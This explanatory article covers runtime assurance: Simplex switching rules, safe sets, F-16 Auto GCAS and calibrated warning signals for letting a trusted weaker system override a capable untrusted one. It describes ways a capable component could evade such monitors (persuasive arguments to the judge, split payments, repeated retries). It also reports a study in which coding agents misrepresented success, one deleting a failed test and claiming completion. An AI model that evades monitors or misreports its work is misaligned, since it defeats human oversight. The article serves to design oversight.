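# When a trusted but weaker system should override a more capable, untrusted one

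## The two components and the choice between them

Engineers often give one job to two systems. The *capable component* does the job better, but nobody has established that it is safe. Operators have good reason to trust the other system, called the *trusted component* or *fallback*, though it does the job less well. A *switching rule* determines which of the two acts, based on the information available at the time. An *override* occurs when the fallback's action replaces the capable component's.

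In a car with power steering, a powered system makes the wheel easy to turn, and a mechanical linkage lets the driver steer, with more effort, if the power fails. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides, uses this example to separate a safety requirement (the driver must never lose control of the steering) from a performance requirement (steering should be easy). The mechanical backup has to meet only the safety requirement. A loss of power is easy to notice, but the rule for switching to a backup is much harder to design when the capable component keeps running and does something harmful.

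Control engineers call the arrangement run time assurance, and its classic form is the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. Slagel, White and colleagues write in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* that its purpose is to make safe use of controllers that are untrusted but "possibly more performant". Other fields have reinvented the idea many times, under names such as emergency braking and sandboxing, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The capable component may be a learned controller, a language model that plans a robot's actions, or a person. Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a hospital patient, whom no one can verify, is operating a potentially lethal device when pressing a button for more morphine.

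Sha also illustrates the whole scheme with a small sorting example. Suppose programmers can prove that Bubble Sort, a slow sorting method, is correct, but cannot prove the same of a much faster program. They run the fast program behind a guard that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. When it finishes, a check goes through the output once to confirm the order. If the output is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted list within a known maximum time.

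That guarantee does not depend on how the fast program works. The main attraction of the design is that engineers can retrain or replace the capable component without repeating the safety argument, because the argument concerns the check and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this independence holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the capable component has no route to the machinery that bypasses the check. Sorting is also an unusually easy case, since a quick check establishes whether the answer is right. For most actions no such check exists, and the rule has to work from partial evidence.

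### Trust and capability

Capability is how well a component does its task, for instance the share of tasks it completes. Trust is justified confidence that the component will not cause the harm in question. In an older usage from computer security, a "trusted" component is one whose failure would break the system's security, whatever the evidence for relying on it. A fallback is also trusted in this older sense because no other component backs it up, so confidence in it needs explicit justification.

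Capability and trustworthiness improve at different rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, and that on one benchmark, GAIA, even the latest models were barely more reliable than earlier ones. Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but they were often less consistent. So a system's capability is some evidence that it can be trusted, but not enough on its own.

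There is also a reason why the weaker component is so often the better understood one. Extra performance usually takes extra complexity, and complexity brings faults. The Illinois slides put this into a simple model in which the probability that a component runs without failure for a time t is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on making it reliable and k is a constant. Take a component that, at full budget, fails on average once in ten years. Its chance of getting through one year is about 90%. If a team splits the same budget across three versions and takes a majority vote, the chance falls to about 83%, because each version gets a third of the effort. If the team instead splits the budget equally between the original and a fallback one tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them works all year is about 99.6%. That last figure assumes that the two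 fail independently and that something always notices when the complex one has failed. Noticing is the switching rule's job, and the model gets it for free.

A designer can trust a fallback on three different grounds.

Verification is the strongest basis for trust where it is available. Bubble Sort and some simple braking and recovery manoeuvres are short enough for a complete proof. But a proof about a physical system relies on a model of it, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system departs significantly from the model.

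A track record can also justify trust in a component too large to prove correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller with control laws based on those of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Such a record covers only the conditions in which it accumulated, so applying it to a different aircraft requires a further argument about how similar the two aircraft are.

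The third ground is that the fallback is too weak to do the harm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a language model released in June 2026, hands certain high-risk requests to a weaker model. At launch that was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By August the fallback was the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) claims only that Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5 can.

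*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes a full inability argument as the claim that a system could not cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. Showing that the system is less able to cause them than a more capable one is not enough. To support the argument, testers devise tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to master, and show that the system fails them even after training aimed at those tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) observes that developers need some other case for safety once models cross the dangerous capability thresholds. A developer who upgrades the fallback therefore has to make the inability argument again.

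Being too weak to cause harm is also a good enough reason to trust a fallback only in some jobs. It is enough for a model that answers chemistry questions, because a bad answer does little damage. It is not enough for an autopilot, because one too weak to endanger anyone can't keep an aircraft flying. Where doing nothing is dangerous, the fallback needs a proof or a track record to show that it can be trusted.

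### What a rule can do with a proposed action

When the capable component proposes an action, the rule can respond in four ways. It can pass the action unchanged, replace it with the fallback's action (an override), modify it just enough to make it safe, or hold it until someone has reviewed it.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the mathematics of replacing and modifying for systems that learn by trial and error. Write s for the current state, a for the proposed action, and φ(s, a) = 1 when a check confirms that a is safe in s. Under replacement, the system executes a if φ(s, a) = 1 and otherwise executes ψ(s), an action known to be safe that depends on the state alone. Under modification, which they call projection, the system executes the action closest to a among those that pass the check. (Their survey includes a further method, masking,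 which restricts the capable component to safe actions before it chooses, so that no unsafe proposal ever arises.)

Modification is often the gentler choice for vehicles. A car that can intervene only by braking at full force is unpleasant to ride in, and Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid switching between two controllers can wear out the machinery. But modification requires more computation at every step. It also requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the choice is among a few discrete options. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small quadrotor, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, despite being simpler. Two benchmark tasks are weak evidence for preferring replacement in general, but they show that the blunter method doesn't always reduce performance.

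Holding an action works only when a delay is safe. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for a recovery. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, saved the student by rolling the wings level and pulling up less than 3,000 feet from the ground. Advice to the operators of an industrial plant allows more time. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing such advice, has a language model propose an action as a written record. An independent evaluator then decides whether the record is eligible and explains which check it failed first. A human reviewer could use such a record.

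Sending the action back for another try, which could be seen as a fifth response, is risky. Suppose a check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, and the capable component may keep proposing until something passes. If every proposal is unsafe, Wan and colleagues calculate that the chance of admitting one is 1 − 0.95^k after k tries, which is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. This calculation treats the checks as independent, and the chance grows more slowly if they tend to fail on the same proposals. The chance grows with retries even if no one intends harm. A designer who allows retries therefore has to set the error rate for the whole sequence of proposals.

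### The two errors and their costs

A switching rule can let a harmful action through, which is a *missed failure*, or override an action that would have been harmless, which is a *needless override*. Engineers also call these two errors missed detections and false alarms.

A needless override loses the difference between the capable component's result and the fallback's, which is usually at most the value of one task. The harm from a missed failure has no such limit. Hobbs and colleagues note that an elevator door that fails to detect a person in its way is far worse than one that reopens for no reason, since the passengers can nearly always take the stairs. Anthropic applied the same reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries. It knew that many legitimate users would get the weaker model, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

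Auto GCAS gives a reason to override sparingly. During its development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, a sudden climb with no collision in prospect, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. It could then make no further rescues. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements as first do no harm, then do not interfere, and last prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking proved critical to the system's acceptance, even though it put collision avoidance last.

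In either case, the rule has to be asymmetric, weighing each error by how bad its consequences are. Where a missed failure is much worse than an unnecessary override, the trusted system should override on suspicions that will usually turn out to be unfounded. Minimizing the number of errors is not enough, because where harmful actions are rare, a rule that never overrides makes very few errors but prevents no harm.

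### A running example

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, an organisation has a capable component and a fallback, and either can attempt any of the organisation's tasks. Each completed task counts as one unit of value.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1,000,000 |
| Share the capable component completes | 90% |
| Share the fallback completes | 60% |
| Advantage of the capable component, per task | 0.3 task |
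| Harmful actions by the capable component, per year | 100 |
| Extra cost of each harmful action, compared with using the fallback | 300 tasks |

The *base rate* is the share of the capable component's actions that are harmful, here 100 in 1,000,000. The organisation does not know in advance which 100 are harmful.

### The questions a designer has to answer

Some systems should not have an override. An override adds cost, complexity and new parts that can fail, and it gives attackers another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one where a simple controller already meets the requirements or where the capable component can be exhaustively verified, and they doubt its value where neither safety nor the mission is at stake. In the remaining cases, the designer has to answer several questions, and their order matters because even a perfect alarm does not help if the fallback cannot take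 over in time.

1. From which states can the fallback still keep the system out of harm, and will the rule act before the system leaves them?
2. What warning signal can a weaker component compute about the actions of a stronger one, before those actions take effect?
3. How high must the signal rise before an override is worth its cost?
4. How much may the organisation lose in total while it tries the capable component out?
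5. How bad can results get if the capable component's advice is wrong?
6. After an override, what has to happen before the capable component gets control back?
7. Which of these answers fail if the capable component behaves well only until it has control?
8. How can anyone tell whether an override improved the outcome, when the action it replaced never took place?

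## Making sure the fallback can take over in time

A fallback can prevent harm only if it gets control early enough. No driver can stop a car moving at 100 miles per hour when it is two feet from a wall. The designer has to work out in advance how late the fallback can take over and still succeed, and the switching rule has to act before then. Control engineering has a method for proving that the fallback will take over in time, but the proof holds only if the engineers have an accurate model of the machine and a precise definition of harm.

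### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which has three main parts. The *advanced controller* is the capable component, and the *baseline controller* is the fallback. The *decision module* is the software that applies the switching rule. In the classic design, engineers verify only the baseline controller and the decision module before the system goes into service.

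The system runs in short, regular intervals, often a fraction of a second long. The same steps happen in each interval:

1. Sensors measure the current *state*, meaning the quantities that matter for safety, such as position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes an action, and the baseline controller computes its own action for the same state.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to predict the state at the next check if the proposed action goes ahead.
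4. If the baseline controller could still keep the system out of harm from that predicted state, the decision module passes the proposed action. Otherwise it substitutes the baseline controller's action.

The baseline controller computes an action even when the system does not need one, so it can take over without delay. Most of the engineering work goes into establishing which states the baseline controller can recover from.

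### States that are not yet harmful, and the safe set

Designers begin by defining harm, for instance as two aircraft coming within 30 metres of each other. Some states that are not yet harmful will still lead to harm whatever anyone does next. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who is slightly more than 30 metres from the lead aircraft but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time to stay outside that limit.

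The *safe set* is the smaller group of states from which the fallback can keep the system out of harm indefinitely. The system never leaves this set while the fallback is acting, a property control engineers call forward invariance.

The switching rule follows from that property. Write s for the present state, a for the proposed action, b(s) for the fallback's action and S for the safe set. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give a formula that amounts to this:

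- action taken = a, if the state that follows from a lies in S
- action taken = b(s), otherwise

Suppose the system starts inside the safe set. If the rule overrides the proposed action, the fallback acts and keeps the system in the set. The rule passes the proposed action only if the next state is in the set. Either way, the system is still in the safe set at the next check, so the same argument applies again, and the system never reaches a harmful state. As in the sorting example, the argument does not depend on how the capable component works.

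The rule has to look one interval ahead. If it acted only after the system had left the safe set, the fallback would take over too late to restore safety.

### A braking example

A car is heading for a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The fallback can do only one thing, which is to brake at 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/2b, which here is 900/12 = 75 m. The safe set therefore consists of all combinations of distance d and speed v for which

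d ≥ v²/2b

The rule checks every 0.1 s, and any action it passes continues until the next check. At 30 m/s the car covers 3 m in that time, so the rule needs 78 m if the capable component proposes to hold its speed. But the component may also be able to accelerate at 3 m/s². After 0.1 s of that, the car has covered slightly more than 3 m and is moving at 30.3 m/s, so it needs another 76.5 m to stop. The rule therefore has to override a proposal to accelerate once the car is within about 79.5 m of the obstacle.

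With τ for the interval between checks and a for the acceleration, the general condition for passing the action is

d − vτ − aτ²/2 ≥ (v + aτ)²/2b

The critical distance depends on what the capable component proposes. At 79 m, the rule has to override full acceleration but can allow a proposal to hold the speed. A rule that doesn't take the proposal into account has to allow for the worst case and override at 79.5 m every time. Checking the proposal therefore avoids some needless overrides.

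The time between checks and the fallback's braking matter much more. If the system checked only once a second, the fallback would have to take over at about 122 m. If the fallback could brake at 8 m/s² and the system checked every 0.1 s, the fallback would not have to take over until about 60 m, and the capable component would keep control for another 19 m. A designer who wants a more useful system may therefore gain more by improving the fallback than by improving the capable component.

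These distances leave almost no room for error. A car at 79.6 m may accelerate for one more interval, and full braking then stops it about 8 cm from the obstacle, so real designs add a buffer.

### Finding the safe set

The inequality for the car defines an *explicit* safe set. Engineers calculate it before the system runs, so each check takes a single comparison. For machines with many interacting variables, the calculation is often too hard or yields a set much smaller than the true one. The smaller set is still safe, but it causes needless overrides because the rule intervenes in states from which the fallback could have recovered later.

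The alternative is to simulate the fallback's manoeuvre at every check. The decision module starts from the predicted next state and computes where the fallback would take the system. It allows the proposed action only if the simulated path avoids harm and ends in a state the system can maintain indefinitely. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle in a holding pattern, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays clear of others. Because the path must end in such a state, a simulation of a few seconds can support a guarantee with no time limit.

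Simulation is also easier to adapt to changing surroundings, since engineers only have to update the model instead of recalculating the whole set. But according to Hobbs and colleagues, its predictions tend to become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. A simulation also checks only separate points along the path, so it can miss a violation between them unless engineers use finer steps or add a margin. Many designs combine the two approaches. Engineers calculate a small set of safe endpoints in advance, and the decision module simulates the route to it. A larger set of endpoints allows a shorter simulation.

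A *barrier certificate* is a way of proving that an explicit set is safe. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, together with a proof that h cannot fall below zero while the fallback acts. For the car, a suitable function is the spare distance:

h = d − v²/2b

Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. If the car accelerates instead, h falls at v(1 + a/b), which is 45 m/s in the example, or 4.5 m in one interval. The rule must therefore override when h is less than 4.5 m. Adding this to the stopping distance of 75 m gives the same 79.5 m as before.

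Estimating the future value of h from its present value and rate of change is a simple case of a Taylor expansion. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) use such expansions to derive the switching rule automatically from the barrier certificate. The resulting conditions take little computation. They applied the method to a microgrid (a small local electricity network) with a neural network as the advanced controller. The system remained safe even under attacks on the neural network.

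A later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to systems for which engineers have only approximate equations and a limit on the error. When the advanced controller was unsafe, the switch came on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so the guarantee sacrificed little of the advanced controller's performance. However, the evidence comes from simulated microgrids, and the average could hide some much earlier switches.

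### Replacing proof of the fallback with checks

All of these methods need a fallback whose behaviour engineers can analyse. When the equations of the machine and its safety limits are linear, engineers can derive a suitable baseline controller and switching rule with a standard calculation. There is no direct method for other systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by letting an unverified baseline controller propose plans and checking each plan before using it.

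At every step, the advanced controller sends its proposed action to the baseline controller. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with this action and continues with its own actions, which should bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system would avoid harm throughout, and would still do so if it repeated the last action forever. Mehmood and colleagues call such a plan permanently safe.

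If the plan passes, the decision module stores it and carries out its first action, which the advanced controller proposed. If the plan fails, the baseline controller crashes, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next action of the plan it stored earlier.

If the system starts with a permanently safe plan, it always has one, however badly both controllers perform. The proof is that the remainder of a permanently safe plan is also permanently safe, and the module only replaces such a plan with another permanently safe plan. For a group of robots at rest, the starting plan can be to stay still.

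This proof would also hold for a useless module that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold. The advanced controller must propose only actions that can begin a safe plan, the baseline controller must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. A faulty baseline controller can cause an accident in the classic design, but here it only makes overrides more frequent. Operators still have to trust the decision module and its model of the machine.

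In the first case study, simulated robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately made both controllers unreliable by limiting their computation. At the eleventh step of a run with seven robots, the baseline controller produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored plan brought all seven to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans. All twelve still reached their targets, and no two came closer together than 1.724 units.

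The second case study simulated groups of F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller steered each aircraft straight across. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Those networks were designed for two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues expected them to make mistakes in larger groups. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

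| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three and fifteen aircraft, the checks made an unsafe system safe. With four aircraft, the networks alone were already safe, but they pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass closer together, which preserved more of the advanced controller's direct routes. The fifteen aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed that pattern.

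Computing time could be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers chose a new course every two seconds. A laptop that simulated fifteen aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight in those two seconds, while an aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. With slow hardware the system would still be safe, because it would keep following stored plans, but the advanced controller would rarely be in charge.

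### Auto GCAS: taking an F-16 from its pilot

In Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, the pilot is the capable component. The fallback is an automatic recovery manoeuvre that pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). It keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground but cannot fly a mission.

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness, become disoriented or fixate on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the system's developers, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

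The Air Force had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. An incapacitated pilot could not respond to a warning. The systems also tended to warn too early, which annoyed alert pilots, and some of them ignored the warnings or switched them off.

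Earlier systems also relied on altitude, which is a poor guide to danger. An aircraft in a steep, fast dive needs far more height to recover than one descending gently. Auto GCAS therefore uses the time left before a recovery becomes impossible. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system finds the aircraft's position on the map, builds a profile of the highest points ahead, and keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Edwards AFB, the California air base where the system was flight-tested. This is the simulation method described above, with a single manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance.

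The designers also had to decide how long to wait before taking over from the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at many angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the engineers measured the time left at that point, with zero meaning that the recovery would just scrape the ground. The study led them to conclude that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds left would not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Burns said that the team designed the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. Waiting this long makes the system more accurate as well as less annoying, since a pilot who has not pulled up by then is probably unaware of the danger.

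#### The ranked requirements

The detailed requirements show what it means in practice to put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions last.

The requirement to do no harm means the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Switching to a fallback whenever something seems wrong is dangerous if the fallback needs the broken part, so the designers chose to leave the pilot in control in that case.

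To avoid interfering, the system stays inactive during landings. Pilots can switch it off, and they can choose a setting with smaller buffers for very low flying, at the price of less protection. The requirements for preventing collisions are simpler: start the recovery when its predicted path meets the terrain profile plus a buffer, and end it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. (How a system should return control is a separate problem, which is harder when the capable component itself is at fault.)

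Pilots also accepted the system because they understood the manoeuvre, which matches their own training. Burns told the magazine that the first pilot the system saved, in November 2014, pulled back on the stick during the recovery and reached 7 g. The aircraft levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than it would have with the automatic manoeuvre alone.

#### The May 2016 save and the record since

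Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the rescue of the unconscious student pilot to 5 May 2016. The aircraft was turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots when he passed out. The instructor called him over the radio, and an automatic voice called out "altitude" shortly before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000 feet, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS began the recovery, during which the student regained consciousness and pulled harder.

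By then, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works when it begins under test conditions, but it does not mean that the system prevents every crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the share of such crashes that the system can prevent at 98%.

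Sources differ on the number of saves. The latest dated count is from 2 December 2026, when Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said the system had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language news report from NEWSru.co.il, gives his figures and adds that Israel's F-16s will receive the system. An undated Lockheed Martin page gives the same totals. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, and that count is probably older.

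The US Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. The F-22 fighter has a cruder version. Its programme office kept the recovery manoeuvre but replaced the terrain scan with a fixed altitude, which is easier to integrate but cannot account for the shape of the ground ahead.

### Where the method stops

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², a rule that overrides at 79.5 m acts too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The designer could assume the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but the rule would then have to override at about 118 m. On a dry road, that is 38 m earlier than necessary.

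A more systematic remedy is to add bounded errors to the model and compute every state the system might reach. The decision module then allows an action only if all of those states are acceptable. Mehmood and colleagues tried this calculation with their seven robots, and it took about two milliseconds on a laptop. The guarantee covers any error within the assumed bounds, but an error outside them, or a hazard the model omits, can still cause harm.

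Auto GCAS has a hazard of this kind. Its map contains terrain but no other aircraft, so a pull-up that avoids the ground could cause a mid-air collision. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed a separate system to prevent such collisions, which chooses among nine manoeuvres, and then began work on combining the two. Combining fallbacks is difficult because escaping one danger may lead into another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might fly into forbidden airspace to avoid the ground.

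The method is also limited when actions are irreversible. A car takes several seconds to reach an obstacle, so the fallback has time to intervene. But a payment or a published document can do harm as soon as it goes out, and a fallback that takes over afterwards cannot undo it. The method can still handle some irreversible actions if their harm builds up measurably. For example, a morphine pump cannot take back a dose, but it can refuse any dose that would raise the amount in the patient's body above a safe limit. If a single action can do all the harm and no measurement identifies it in advance, knowing that the fallback is safe does not help the rule decide whether to allow that action.

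For many tasks, nobody can define a safe set. Engineers can describe a car by its distance and speed, but legal advice and a company's business decisions have no comparable list of quantities. The organisation in the running example has this problem, since no known boundary separates its 100 harmful actions a year from the rest. It can at best estimate how likely each action is to be harmful, perhaps with a system trained on past cases.

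## Finding a warning signal the weaker component can read

Where engineers cannot define a safe set, the switching rule needs a *warning signal*, a score that rises with the chance that a proposed action is harmful. The score must be ready before the action takes effect and must come from something the designer trusts, so a weaker system usually has to judge a stronger one. Similarly, an amateur watching a chess grandmaster can spot an illegal move at once but can't tell whether a strange sacrifice is a blunder or the start of a win.

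### When checking is easier than doing

Mathematicians may need years to find a proof, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a simple program can check every step. A programmer can run a test suite on code that nobody on the team could have written. A morphine pump can block an excessive dose without any knowledge of medicine. In each case, someone wrote down the criterion beforehand, and the check covers everything the criterion mentions.

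The check is much less useful when the criterion leaves something out. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem the engineers needed. A program can pass every test and still send customer records to a stranger. Other harms depend on future events. A business plan may take a year to fail, and a reviewer who could reliably foresee the failure would be about as good at planning as the plan's author.

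The judge's one advantage is that it only has to recognise harm, not find the best action. A bank clerk can stop a transfer to an unknown account without understanding the deal behind it.

### Kinds of signal

The signal that takes the least computation is a rule check, which compares the proposed action with a fixed list or limit. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes one that compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with those of known illegal material. The capable component cannot change the result of a rule check by arguing, but it can get past the check by doing the same thing in a form the rule doesn't cover, such as making several small payments instead of one large one. Rule checks also miss harms that nobody thought to list.

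Predicting an action's consequences can reveal harms that are not on any list. The braking example used a formula to make this prediction. For robots that work from camera images, engineers train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the situation after an action. Harms that the model fails to predict go undetected. The capable component cannot directly control a separate world model, but it can take the system into situations that were absent from the model's training.

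A rule could also treat disagreement between the two components as a warning, since the fallback often computes its own action anyway. This would raise many false alarms, because the capable component is useful for doing things the fallback would not. In the running example, the capable component completes 90% of tasks and the fallback 60%, so their results must differ on at least 300,000 tasks a year, of which at most 100 are harmful. The rule would also miss any mistake that both components make, and a capable component can keep disagreement low by staying close to what the fallback would do.

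The trusted component can instead read the proposed action and estimate the chance of harm. This signal is the most flexible but also the most limited by the trusted component's ability, because it will give a low score to harm it doesn't understand. The capable component can influence the estimate through anything it writes for the trusted component to read, so it is safer to show the trusted component the action and the facts without the capable component's arguments for the action.

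Finally, the rule can use the capable component's own report. That component knows the most about the work, but it also has more control over this signal than over any other. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests.

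### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often actions turn out to be harmful, so that about 10% of the actions scored at 10% are harmful. A calibrated score may still fail to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. In the running example, a judge that scored every action at 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A score that ranks actions well but has the wrong scale is much better, because the designer can correct the scale with data.

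To test calibration, engineers group past actions by score and count the harmful ones in each group. This is slow when harm is rare. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 actions contains one harmful action on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none. Engineers therefore tend to test on collections with a much higher share of harmful actions than occurs in service, and they must then correct the scores. Suppose half the test cases are harmful, and a certain score means a 90% chance of harm among them, or odds of nine to one. In service, harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to one, so the same score means only about a 0.09% chance of harm.

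### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration does not require the judge to give honest probabilities. It measures how wrong the judge has been and adds a margin to match. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it to a judge that predicts a safety margin, a number that is positive if the fallback could still avoid harm. The procedure is:

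1. Set aside n cases that the judge did not see in training. Find the true safety margin in each, for instance by simulating the fallback from that point and recording how close it comes to harm.
2. Work out how far the judge overestimated the margin in each case, counting underestimates as zero.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α and sort the overestimates from smallest to largest. The correction q is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
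4. For each new action, subtract q from the predicted margin. Override if the result is zero or less.

With 99 cases and an α of 10%, q is the 90th smallest overestimate. If the new case is of the same sort as the other 99, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds q at most 10% of the time. This limit holds even for a poor judge, but a poor judge gets a larger correction, which leads to more overrides.

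The error rate covers all cases together, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that rare harmful actions will be caught. An α of 1% would allow 10,000 errors a year in the running example, and all 100 harmful actions could be among them. Lowering α to 0.01% takes at least 9,999 calibration cases, and the permitted errors could still all fall on harmful actions. An organisation with records of 99 harmful actions could calibrate on those alone. If it sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest warning score among them, a new harmful action of the same kind will score below the threshold, and so be missed, at most 10% of the time. This limit doesn't cover new kinds of harm.

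Tabbara and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding another coming the other way. They trained five judges, each with its own fallback, calibrated them on 10,000 cases, and set α at 6%. Without any override, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With a single judge, it failed in 2% to 22% of trials, depending on the judge. With a combination that used whichever judge and fallback looked safest at each moment, it failed in 4%. The difference between 2% and 4% is one failure, so 50 trials are too few to tell the better versions apart.

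The worst of the five judges also had the largest correction, so its rule was the most cautious. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this rule switched to the fallback too early. The fallback had learned mostly from situations close to danger, and it behaved unpredictably when it took over far from danger. A learned fallback may therefore become less safe when it is used more often.

Switching early also undermines the guarantee, because the car now meets different situations from those in the calibration set. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage: they run the finished system from fresh starting points and count the failures. This tests the rule, the judge and the fallback together, but it needs many runs. Two failures in 50 runs would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a system that stays safe only 88% of the time.

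### Adjusting the correction after errors

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Their method keeps a working error rate αₜ and changes it after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, errₜ is 1 if the judge's latest overestimate exceeded the correction and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the method reacts. A lower αₜ means a larger correction, so the switching rule requires a higher predicted margin before it allows an action.

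Take a target of 20% and a γ of 0.05. Each error lowers αₜ by 0.04, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. The working rate therefore stays level only if one step in five is an error. If errors are more frequent, αₜ keeps falling. Below zero, the correction becomes infinite and the rule overrides everything, so no further error can occur until αₜ has recovered. This is why the long-run error rate approaches 20% whatever the data are like. After T steps, the difference between the observed rate and the target is at most

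(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps in this example, and 1.7 after 1,000.

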